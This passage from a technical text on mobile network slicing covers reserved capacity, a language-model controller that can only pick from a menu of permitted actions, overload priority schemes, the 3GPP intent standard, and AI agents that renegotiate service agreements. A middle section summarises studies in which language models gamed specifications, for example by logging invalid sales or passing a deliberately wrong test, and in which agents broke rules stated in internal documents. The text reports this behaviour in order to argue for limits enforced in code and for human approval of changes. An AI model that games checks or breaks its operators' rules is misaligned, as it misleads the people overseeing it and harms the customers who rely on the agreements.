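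Prioritised blocks avoid most of this waste. In the earlier example, the optimiser lent out the crane's reserve by changing the slices' shares and could not get it back in time for a burst. The base station's scheduler reassigns blocks in every time slot (about 1 ms or less), so it can lend the same blocks at much lower risk. Some risk remains because the definition sets no time limit for returning borrowed blocks, and because a device has to request capacity before it can send on the uplink. These are reasons to give the crane a small dedicated share as well. Two per cent of the cell is four blocks, which carry about 5 Mbps with a good signal and nearly 2 Mbps with a bad one. That is enough for the commands, and the camera pictures can wait a few milliseconds for the other blocks.

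A larger reserve isn't always better. Sonaglio and colleagues also tried minimum shares of 40%, 60% and 80%, and the drone's delay stayed between 56 and 58 ms. The drone used about a tenth of the cell whatever the minimum was, so the unused part of its reserve rose from 50% to 87%. Total throughput in the cell did not fall, but the operator could not have sold the unused reserved blocks to anybody else as guaranteed capacity.

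Services that send little data need only a very small reserve. The policy works in whole percentages, so the smallest minimum it can set is 1%. In the 50 Mbps cell from the section on meters, this is 500 kbps, about 450 times what 1,000 meters send on average. If all the meters report at once, their readings take two seconds to send, or ten if the poor signal in the cellars cuts the rate to a fifth. The operator gives up at most 1% of the cell, and almost nothing if other slices can use the reserved blocks when the meters aren't sending.

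But reserved blocks don't help a meter that can't connect. The policy can also reserve a share of the device connections that a cell supports. 3GPP's list of resource types doesn't include capacity for connection requests, so the operator has to protect that separately.

### A language model with a menu

Some operators will want software to adjust limits during overload. Moreira, Moreira and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Orchestration for SLA-Constrained Network Slicing in Programmable Mobile Data Planes*, let a language model do this, but it can only choose from a list of permitted actions. Their system controls the core-network software that forwards users' data and enforces a maximum bit rate for each slice. The test network had two Gold slices limited to 200 Mbps each, two Silver slices limited to 150 Mbps each and one Bronze slice limited to 100 Mbps.

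For every 10-second window of traffic, the system goes through the same steps:

1. Fixed code measures how much traffic arrived, how much got through and how much the limits stopped.
2. The code prepares a list of permitted sets of limits. Gold limits stay at their initial values. During an overload, the limits of the overloaded class may stay the same or fall. During recovery, the only choice is the original set.
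3. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, picks an option by its identifier. It never writes a rate itself.
4. The code checks that the option is on the list, fits the total rate budget and obeys the rules. If a check fails, the current limits stay in force.
5. The code compares the chosen limits with the current ones, sends any change to the network and logs the decision.

The model also writes down a reason, which the system stores for later inspection but otherwise ignores.

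The researchers compared five controllers, with ten runs each. Each run went through normal traffic, a Bronze overload, a Silver overload and recovery. Rates in the table are in Mbps.

| Controller | Gold limit in the two overloads | Total throughput, Bronze overload | Total throughput, Silver overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static: never changes a limit | 200, 200 | 562 | 650 |
| Threshold: cuts the overloaded class | 200, 200 | 508 | 575 |
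| Greedy: moves capacity to the overloaded class | 180, 170 | 562 | 650 |
| Language model, less restricted | 200, 200 | 531 | 586 |
| Language model, restricted menu | 200, 200 | 534 | 579 |

The greedy controller cut the Gold limit from 200 to 180 and then to 170 Mbps. The two language-model controllers left it at 200 Mbps in all 480 windows. This is weak evidence about the model's judgement, because with the Gold limits fixed, software that picked an option at random would have done the same. The design appeals to operators because keeping the Gold limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

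The less restricted version could also raise limits during an overload. It often cut a limit, restored it and cut it again, although each setting passed the checks on its own. It made 80 such reversals in 240 windows. With the restricted menu there were none, and the number of changes fell from 124 to 32. The lack of reversals again follows from the rule, since a limit that can only fall can't return to an earlier value.

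The less restricted version also had 50 decisions rejected, mostly because the model chose one set of limits and declared an action that didn't match it. The restricted version had no rejections, because its code works out the action from the limits the model chose.

By these measures, however, the static controller did at least as well as the restricted menu. It kept the Gold limits at 200, made no reversals and delivered 5% more traffic in the first overload and 12% more in the second. Cutting Bronze and Silver is meant to leave more room for Gold, but Moreira and colleagues did not measure whether Gold traffic arrived faster or more reliably. They acknowledge this limitation and add that only a comparison with fixed code choosing from the same menu could show what the language model contributes.

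The greedy controller raised Bronze's limit from 100 to 160 Mbps while Bronze was overloaded, yet total throughput stayed within 0.01 Mbps of the static controller's. Either the other classes lost what Bronze gained, or the higher limit made no difference. The missing figures would also help to show which happened.

The system is also slow. The model usually answered in about 2.7 seconds, but the median time between decisions was 44 seconds, so a burst of traffic from a crane could be over before new limits took effect. The researchers don't report how long an overload lasted before the limits changed.

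### Ceilings and floors

The pinned Gold limit is a maximum rate, so a Gold slice with an unchanged limit of 200 Mbps could have received 200 Mbps, 20 Mbps or nothing. The port needs a guaranteed minimum rate or share, and a log of unchanged maximum rates is no evidence that it has one.

Ceilings on everybody else can create a floor, though. Suppose the slices share a link with capacity C, and the link never stands idle while somebody has data waiting. A slice can then always get at least

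C − (the sum of the other slices' ceilings)

up to its own ceiling. For one Gold slice in the experiment, the other four ceilings add up to 600 Mbps. On a link that carries 800 Mbps, its floor is 200. If the link carries only 650, the floor is 50, and cutting Bronze from 100 to 50 raises it to 100. So tightening the lower classes can protect Gold, even though Gold's own limit has nothing to do with it.

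Sonaglio and colleagues have some evidence that this works. When they limited the rate of the neighbouring devices instead of giving the drone a minimum share, its delay fell to 65 ms, nearly as low as with the minimum.

However, a floor that depends on other slices' ceilings is fragile. In a radio cell, capacity C falls whenever signals weaken, and the floor falls by the same amount. With the ceilings at their initial values, a Gold slice has no floor once the link carries 600 Mbps or less. Adding a slice with its own ceiling also lowers the floor unless somebody reduces the other ceilings, whereas a minimum share of 8% stays at 8% when a new customer arrives.

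### Rules in prompts and rules in code

Moreira and colleagues also stated the order of priority in the model's prompt as Gold, then Silver, then Bronze. Several studies from 2026 suggest that the prompt alone would have been a much weaker safeguard for Gold.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight tasks in which a language model can score well by doing something its user wouldn't want. In one, the model records sales on the last day of a quarter and can reach its quota only by logging invalid ones. In another, it must write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. Every leading model they tried gamed most of the tasks at least some of the time. Training models to reason with reinforcement learning made this more common, raising the rate by 32% to 170% across four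 pairs of models.

The researchers then told the models not to use the specific trick each task allowed. Cheating fell for every model except one that had rarely cheated anyway. It dropped almost to zero in the sales task but only a little in the programming tasks. An operator would probably have less success, because the researchers knew exactly which trick to forbid. The models, which included Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, are no longer the newest, and none of the tasks involved a network, although the sales quota is much like a service target.

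Where a rule is written also affects whether an agent follows it. For *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created 97 office scenarios in which an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, with nobody available to ask. They told 12 open models to keep going until the work was done. The models broke the rule in 8.5% of runs when the user had stated it in the instructions, and in 43.6% when it was in an internal document. In 98% of the violations involving an internal document, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it used any work tools, so failure to see the rule doesn't explain the difference.

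The promise to the port is most likely to be in such a document. The scenarios forced a conflict every time. Ordinary network management would produce far fewer conflicts, but a busy cell does produce this kind. Depending on the model, rules in documents were broken in 1% to 90% of cases. Even at 1%, an agent that faced such a conflict every 15 minutes would break the rule about once a day.

Code can remove the forbidden action. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an airline's customer-service agent that had to follow a written policy, but whose booking tool carried out any correctly formed command. The researchers added four checks in code that could reject a command before it ran. With the checks, a small, older model completed 42.0% of tasks correctly, up from 29.6%. With a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, the checks still rejected at least one command in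 43 of 250 trials.

One of the four checks produced nearly all of the small model's improvement, and it was right all 161 times it rejected a command. Another was right only 5% of the time. A badly written rule in code blocks good actions every time it applies, so somebody has to review its rejections. The airline system also let a command through if a check crashed. For a crane, a better default is to keep the current limits, as Moreira and colleagues' code does after a failed check.

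The code also has to check the total that would result from an action, as well as the action itself, because actions that are each permitted can add up to too much. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes customer-service agents that each pay compensation within their own limit but together exceed the company's cap. In a network, three programs might each have permission to borrow 3% of the cell from the crane, and together they could take its whole 8% reserve without any of them exceeding its limit.

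A prompt is still useful for explaining which permitted option is preferable. If the model misunderstands the prompt, it chooses a poor option, but one that is still acceptable to the operator.

### Situations that nobody listed

OnSlicing's learned policy used less than half the resources of its rule-based policy, and an operator that relied on fixed rules everywhere would give up most of that saving. The operator can instead give the alarms, the meters and the crane's commands small fixed reserves and let the optimiser divide the rest.

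Situations that the designer didn't foresee are harder to handle. Moreira and colleagues' rules cover an overload of Bronze or Silver. If Gold itself is overloaded, no option can raise its limit. If a damaged cable halves the link's capacity, cutting one class may not be enough. And if the software cuts Bronze by mistake, the limit can't rise again until the overload phase ends. In the experiment, the controller got the start and end of each phase from the test schedule. On a real network, the software would have to detect the phases itself, and an error could keep Bronze at its lowest limit for hours.

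A list of permitted actions should therefore include "none of these", which keeps the reserves in place and alerts a person. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested such an option in a data-entry task with one missing assignment, telling the models to skip anything they couldn't solve. The rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except one, for which it fell to 7%. A similar option helped less in the programming tasks.

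The operator can then add options as new situations come up, testing each one first. Three possible limits for Silver and three for Bronze give nine combinations, so trying each under 20 traffic patterns takes 180 tests. A controller that is allowed to set any rate has too many possible settings to test this thoroughly. Sequences of choices also need testing, because the 80 reversals formed an unacceptable pattern out of individually acceptable steps.

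No list of permitted actions helps if the cell can't carry what the operator has reserved. If rain or interference weakens every signal at once, the crane may need 21% of the blocks, and other customers may also need two or three times their usual share. The minimum shares would still add up to less than 100%, but several services would miss their targets, and someone would have to decide which to cut back first.

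## When the agreements cannot all be met, and who may relax them

Suppose a cell can carry 100 units of traffic. Broadband needs 90, the control slice for the port's cranes needs 20, and the meters need 5. That makes 115, so the cell is overloaded and no division of its capacity meets every target.

If the operator has written all three needs as constraints, a solver reports that the problem has no solution and returns no allocation. A method that uses multipliers keeps raising them, and a filter rejects every action. The base station still has to handle the next packet, so the network falls back on whatever a programmer chose for this case. It might keep the last settings, or cut every slice in proportion, as Yin and colleagues' system does. A proportional cut gives broadband 78.3 units, control 17.4 and the meters 4.3, which breaks all three agreements when breaking one would have been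 enough.

A specification therefore has to state which service yields first, and how far.

### The same weights, opposite results

One common method gives each service a weight and minimises the weighted sum of the shortfalls. Let the weights be 0.4 for broadband, 0.4 for control and 0.2 for the meters, and let b, c and m be their shortfalls in units of capacity. The solver minimises

0.4b + 0.4c + 0.2m

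where the shortfalls add up to 15. A unit taken from the meters costs 0.2, and a unit taken from either of the others costs 0.4. The solver therefore cuts the meters to zero and takes the remaining ten units from broadband and control in any mixture, because every mixture scores the same. The cranes could lose half their capacity simply because of the order in which the solver tried the options.

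Now suppose the designer counts each shortfall as a share of what the service needs:

0.4b/90 + 0.4c/20 + 0.2m/5

The penalty for cutting one unit is now 0.0044 for broadband, 0.02 for control and 0.04 for the meters. The optimiser therefore cuts all 15 units from broadband and meets the other two services' requirements in full. Broadband was previously the service best protected from cuts, and it is now the only one cut, even though the weights are the same.

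Other ways of counting give other answers:

| What the score counts | Broadband gets | Control gets | Meters get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of shortfall | 80 to 90 | 10 to 20 | 0 |
| Shortfall as a share of need | 75 | 20 | 5 |
| The square of that share | 75.8 | 19.3 | 4.9 |
| Missed targets, whatever their size | 75 or 90 | 20 or 5 | 5 |

Penalising the square of each shortfall spreads the shortfall across all three services, so they all miss their targets. Counting missed targets treats a miss on broadband the same as a miss on control, so the solver may cut either. Once one of them misses its target, delivering part of its traffic does not improve the objective.

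Shares of need are the best default of the four. The meters' weight would have to fall from 0.2 to below 0.022 before the solver cut them ahead of broadband. But if the broadband provider registers nine slices of 10 units each, and each gets a weight of 0.4, a unit cut from any of them counts for 0.04. That is twice as much as a unit cut from control, so the cranes lose 15 of their 20 units. To prevent this, the operator has to divide the weight whenever a customer divides a slice.

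A weak signal can also reverse the order, because the solver allocates resource blocks. If a crane behind a stack of containers needs five times as many blocks per unit as a phone does, taking a block from the crane counts as a loss of only 0.004, compared with 0.0044 for broadband. The solver therefore cuts the crane first, when it has the most trouble getting its commands through.

### A strict order

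With one shared resource and costs that rise in a straight line, the weighted sum is really a priority list. Only the order of the costs per unit affects the result, and the designer may never have looked at that order. An operator can write the list directly instead. The software then works through it:

1. Make the shortfall of the most important service as small as possible.
2. Do the same for the next service, without increasing the first one's shortfall.
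3. Continue down the list.

Ranking meters first, control second and broadband third gives them 5, 20 and 75 units respectively. No gain for broadband can outweigh a loss for the cranes, however weak the cranes' signal is. A strict order is also easy to explain to a customer.

The main fault of the priority order is that it can give a service far more capacity than the benefit justifies. A crane that has almost lost its signal could take half the cell for the last 1% of its data while thousands of phones get nothing. The operator should therefore limit how many blocks get priority, for example by putting control traffic first only for up to a quarter of the cell. The order is also too crude for a severe overload. If capacity fell to 25 units, the meters and cranes would take all of it, and nobody nearby could send a text message.

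It helps to rank levels of service instead of whole services. At each level below, the service still does something useful. The figures are invented.

| Step | What changes | Total need afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broadband falls from 90 to 40: video at lower quality | 65 |
| 2 | Control falls from 20 to 8: cranes at half speed, fewer cameras | 53 |
| 3 | Meters fall from 5 to 1: readings may wait several hours | 49 |
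| 4 | Broadband falls from 40 to 10: calls and messages only | 19 |
| 5 | Control falls from 8 to 2: enough to lower a load and stop | 13 |

With 100 units, the software needs only part of step 1. With 60, it needs steps 1 and 2, and can return the seven spare units to broadband. Below 13 units, even all the steps on the list are not enough, and a person has to decide.

Unlike a weighted sum, this list can reflect that a crane may need 8 units to work at half speed and not work at all with 7. Only the port can say what those levels are, so somebody has to ask it.

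### Refusing new customers

The operator can also avoid some overloads through admission control, which means checking whether the network can serve a new customer along with the existing ones before accepting it. If the port had asked for service last, the operator would have seen that broadband and the meters left only 5 units, and could have refused the port or offered it those 5.

This protects existing customers, but it ranks services by date of arrival. A video company that signed in March would keep its 90 units, and a hospital that asked in April would get nothing. The operator can hold back some capacity for services it considers important, but that capacity then goes unsold.

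Admission control also can't help when capacity falls afterwards. An operator might admit 115 units of need to a cell that carries 120, and then heavy interference might cut the cell's capacity to 100. The admission test also depends on how much traffic the operator assumes each customer will send. An operator that overbooks, as in Salvat and colleagues' system, needs an overload order more than a cautious operator does.

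### What the 3GPP standard provides

The 3GPP standard TS 28.312 specifies how to tell a network what result somebody wants while leaving the method to software. The current text is version 19.5.0, which ETSI published in April 2026 as *Management and orchestration; Intent driven management services for mobile networks*. The standard calls such a request an *intent*, the party that states it the *consumer*, and the software that fulfils it the *producer*.

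The consumer need not be the paying customer. In one of the standard's examples, a customer wants to book capacity for a live video broadcast, and the operator acts as the consumer by asking its own radio management system whether the booking is possible.

An intent contains one or more *expectations*, each with its own targets. A target has a name, a condition and a value, such as "downlink latency, less than, 10 ms". The consumer can also restrict where and when the target applies. For a radio service, the standard's guidelines list targets for latency, data rate per device and number of devices, but none for reliability.

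The standard includes a form of admission control called the feasibility check. The producer tests whether it can fulfil a new intent alongside the existing ones and answers "feasible" or "infeasible". The information model allows only two reasons for a refusal, an invalid request or a conflict with another intent, so a lack of capacity would presumably count as a conflict.

A check can also go out of date, because a consumer can ask for a check alone and activate the intent later, and the activation doesn't trigger a new check. If the port checks on Monday and activates on Friday, the operator may have sold the capacity in between, unless it set the capacity aside.

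Two targets conflict when pursuing one degrades the other. The producer should then inform the consumer and may recommend changing or deleting an intent. It normally chooses which intent by priority, which runs from 1 (highest) to 100. The default is 1, so an intent has top priority until somebody lowers it.

If two intents have equal priority, the producer checks a yes-or-no setting called pre-emption capability, which is off by default. The newer intent yields unless it alone has the setting switched on. If the consumer left an alarm service at its default values and then added a video service with pre-emption switched on, the producer would recommend changing or deleting the alarm service.

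These priorities rank only the intents of a single consumer. ETSI notes that handling priorities across consumers is "left to implementation". If the broadband provider, the port and the electricity company each state their own intents, the operator therefore has to decide who gets the 100 units.

### Weights that mean several things

For trade-offs inside an intent, the consumer can give each expectation and each target a preference weight, a whole number from 0 to 10, where a larger number means a stronger preference. The default is zero, which makes the expectation or target optional under the standard. If the port fills in its latency target but overlooks the weight, the software may treat the latency limit as optional.

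The targets are also listed from most to least important, so the first one could have a weight of zero. The definitions of the two fields include no rule for whether the order or the weight takes precedence.

When the producer can't fulfil all of an intent, it can use the weights to degrade the intent automatically, fulfilling only part of it. In the standard's example, a consumer has a preference for low end-to-end latency, a higher preference for low latency over the radio link, and a minimum data rate of 50 Mbps. If the radio latency is out of reach, the producer may satisfy only the other two, which means dropping the expectation with the higher preference. That makes sense if "preference" means something the consumer would be especially pleased to get, but it would unpleasantly surprise a port that had entered a 10 to mean "protect this to the end".

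The example comes from 3GPP's *Rel-19 CR TS 28.312 Add New Use Case, Requirements, and Solution* (2024), a proposal by ZTE, Nokia and Deutsche Telekom. 3GPP added the proposal to the standard almost word for word in March 2025, including the default of zero.

A second proposal from the same meeting, 3GPP's *Rel-19 CR TS 28.312 Negotiation on intent fulfilment* (2024), also became part of the standard, with more changes. It lets the producer offer the consumer several possible outcomes and describe the effects of each. The consumer can then pick one, rate them from 0 to 100, or supply a formula for choosing between them.

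The final text adds that the producer may use those descriptions to report effects on the same consumer's other intents, but must not report effects on anyone else's, because consumers are not supposed to know about each other's intents.

That is reasonable between competitors, but it can hide harm. Suppose the operator's energy team asks for a 20% saving, and one option is to switch off the only carrier that reaches meters in cellars. If the electricity company is a separate consumer, the energy team's report has to leave the meters out. Somebody else at the operator needs to see all the intents together before the change takes effect.

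### Does the exchange rate come back?

Depending on how the software uses them, preference weights may let the optimiser trade services away, as a penalty for breach does. The standard gives no formula for applying them. Suppose one consumer enters weights of 4, 4 and 2 for the three services in the 100-unit example. One vendor's software could treat the numbers as a ranking and relax the meters' agreement first. Another's could multiply them by each service's relative shortfall and relax broadband's instead.

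The standard's *utility functions* are more clearly an exchange rate. A utility function turns the network's performance into a satisfaction score between 0 and 100, with a weight for each quantity. When no solution satisfies every intent, the producer may choose the one with the highest total. The standard says the scores may need normalising if they use different scales. Vendors supply the functions, so a vendor's software may settle the choice between units and shares, which reversed the result in the 100-unit example.

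Customers often want an exchange rate between different measures of their own service. The port is harmed by both blurred camera pictures and late commands, so it is well placed to say how much of one it would accept to avoid the other. But when the software adds up scores from different customers, it can make one customer's service worse to improve another's.

Adding up scores also rewards exaggeration. Suppose two customers each need 10 units, only 15 are available, and a fully served customer scores 100. The first customer says its score falls in proportion to any shortfall, so it would score 50 with 5 units. The second says anything less than 10 units is worthless. Splitting the capacity equally gives a total of 75, all from the first customer. Giving the second customer 10 units and the first the remaining 5 raises the total to 150. The customer that was honest about its flexibility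 gets half of what it needs and will probably claim to be inflexible next time.

An operator can safely use weights for one customer's own trade-offs. A published order of levels is better for trade-offs between customers, because nobody can move up the order by changing a formula.

### Meeting a limit by moving it

All these methods assume that the limits stay fixed during an overload. If software can also change the limits, it has an easier way to meet them. For example, raising the crane's latency limit from 10 ms to 14 ms turns a breach into full compliance without making any command arrive sooner.

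ETSI's standard lets the consumer change or delete an intent. The producer can only recommend changes, but it can suspend an intent because of a conflict or a shortage of resources, and the network then stops trying to fulfil it. For a crane driver, suspension may be as bad as deletion. It is still better than an unannounced change to the limit, because the original target stays on record and the intent's status shows that the network isn't fulfilling it.

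The protection is weaker if the consumer is a program. The standard describes a consumer that asks for a report whenever the network misses a target and the measured value has been stable for a while. The consumer may then make the target easier. A person might ring the port before doing this, but a program might do it every time. If latency settled at 14 ms, the program would raise the limit to 14 ms. After the next bad month it might raise the limit to 19 ms, and nothing in the procedure would bring it back down.

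Customers also might not notice a changed target, because in the information model a change to an intent's priority triggers a notification but a change to a target's value doesn't. A separate clause recommends sending a report whenever somebody modifies an intent. The operator should make that report compulsory and send it to the paying customer as well as to the consumer.

### Agents that bargain over the agreement

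Some researchers want agents to renegotiate agreements continuously. In *Agoran*, Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues (2025) argue that today's fixed agreements gradually stop matching what the network can deliver and what customers need. Their system gives every customer a language-model agent to bargain for them.

The customers state their goals in ordinary language. An optimiser then calculates three Pareto-optimal offers, meaning that no other offer improves one goal without making another worse. The customers' agents choose among the offers after reading each other's messages, live measurements and relevant rules. A mediator agent helps them agree, and the system sends the result to the radio controller.

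Three "branches" of software govern the market:

- The legislative branch looks up contracts, standards and regulations and turns them into constraints.
- The executive branch monitors the network and issues the instructions.
- The judicial branch scores each message for trustworthiness and can warn, fine or credit an agent.

On a private 5G testbed with signal conditions recorded from moving vehicles, the agents agreed in a single round. Compared with a static baseline, broadband throughput rose by 37%, latency in the urgent slice fell by 73%, and the network used 8.3% fewer resource blocks. The paper calls the first two figures *negotiated* throughput and latency, which suggests they are the values the agents agreed on and not necessarily what devices received.

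Carballo González, Chergui and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Native Orchestration in the 6G Continuum*, leave less open to negotiation. Two agents, one for safety messages between vehicles with a latency limit of about 10 ms and one for broadband, divide 550 Mbps of radio throughput and the processing power of a nearby data centre. They take turns making offers for at most five rounds, and each agent tests the offers in a simulation of the network. Once they agree, the software applies the agreed division.

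| | Chatzistefanidis and colleagues | Carballo González and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | An optimiser, with three offers | The two agents in turn |
| Who approves | The customers' agents | The two agents |
| What they decide | Terms of the agreement and the resources behind them | Shares of throughput and processing |
| What is fixed | Rules that the legislative branch retrieves | Total capacity, the 3 ms physical minimum and apparently the 10 ms limit |
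| What people do | State their goals | State their goals |

The vehicle service's 99.999th percentile latency was the required 10 ms whether its agent used average delays or conditional value at risk. But using conditional value at risk cut broadband's worst delays from about 77 to 49 ms and raised the median energy saving from 3.5% to 5.5%. In Chergui and colleagues' earlier negotiation experiment, by contrast, the cautious agents had saved less energy. Each forecast used only 100 simulation runs, again far too few to estimate a 99.999th percentile.

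Neither system gives the customer a limit that the software cannot bargain away. In the 2026 study, the 3 ms minimum stops the agents from promising something physically impossible, but it doesn't stop them from delivering too little. Compliance with the agreement and energy use both count towards the score the agents use to judge offers, and each Mbps they give up saves 0.1 W. The paper doesn't give the weight on compliance, so the reader can't calculate how large an energy saving would justify a breach.

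*Agoran* includes constraints from contracts, but its legislative agents also "curate and evolve" the collection of rules and clauses. Separation of powers is a good way to stop one customer from dominating the others, but in a state it works because people with different interests hold the powers. Three branches of software running on similar language models would lose nothing if a load fell, and they could easily misread the port's contract in the same way.

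The agents may also differ in ability. In *Agoran*'s tests, a small model trained on 100 example dialogues reached about 80% of GPT-4.1's decision quality and settled in 1.3 seconds. If the broadband provider uses a large model and the electricity company a small, cheap one, the meters may do worse in every negotiation, whatever their needs.

Carballo González and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they list accountability, auditable actions and enforceable limits on agents' decisions among the open challenges, and say that these require new mechanisms.

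### The case for flexible agreements

The argument for renegotiation is stronger than these weaknesses suggest. A port with no ship at the quay doesn't need 20 units, and reserving them helps nobody. Customers' needs also change faster than lawyers can rewrite contracts. In an overload, the port may know that it could manage at half speed for ten minutes, while the operator knows only that the contract promises full speed. If software could request a temporary reduction from the port, both sides might do better.

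Approval by a person also takes time, and a burst of traffic can begin and end before anyone reads the message about it. Someone who receives 50 requests a night will soon approve them without reading them, which protects the port no better than automatic approval.

The objections concern who gives consent, and when. An agent bargaining during an overload has to choose between bad offers, and a docker working under the crane has no agent to bargain for them. The port's agent might accept a lower fee for a looser limit every evening, because it is scored on the saving but not on the risk. After an accident, the operator could argue that the port's own software had agreed to the looser limit, and the port could reply that no person there had approved it.

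However, most of the benefits don't require software to change a limit. The port and the operator can agree beforehand on the levels in the step table, their order, the notice the cranes need before slowing down, and the price. Software can then switch between levels in a fraction of a second. The port's agent can also release capacity while the quay is empty, provided that the network can return it before a crane starts work. The agents can still bargain over many things, but they can only reach results that people at the port have already accepted.

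The authority to make each kind of change could look like this:

| Change | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Divide capacity within the current levels | The optimiser |
| Move a service to another agreed level | Fixed code, when measurements show an overload |
| Release unused capacity for a stated time | The customer or its agent |
| Change a limit, a level or how the network measures it | The customer and a named person at the operator |
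| Change the order between customers | A named person at the operator, with notice to every customer affected |

The operator can enforce this with access rights. The optimiser's account should be able to read the intents but not modify them, and any program that acts as a consumer needs the same restriction on the fields that hold limits. Every temporary change should have an expiry time, so the old limit returns unless somebody renews the change.

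This arrangement will sometimes be too rigid. A flood might destroy half the masts in a town, and the best use of the remaining capacity might not be on any list. The named person then needs the power to override the order at once and tell the customers afterwards. But the override should change only what the network does, not the contract's limits. The operator should still record every missed target as a breach, even if everyone agrees that missing it was right. The parties can waive the compensation later. If the operator rewrote the limits to fit the emergency, its figures would show a month without breaches, and nobody planning next year's capacity would learn from them that the network had been too small.
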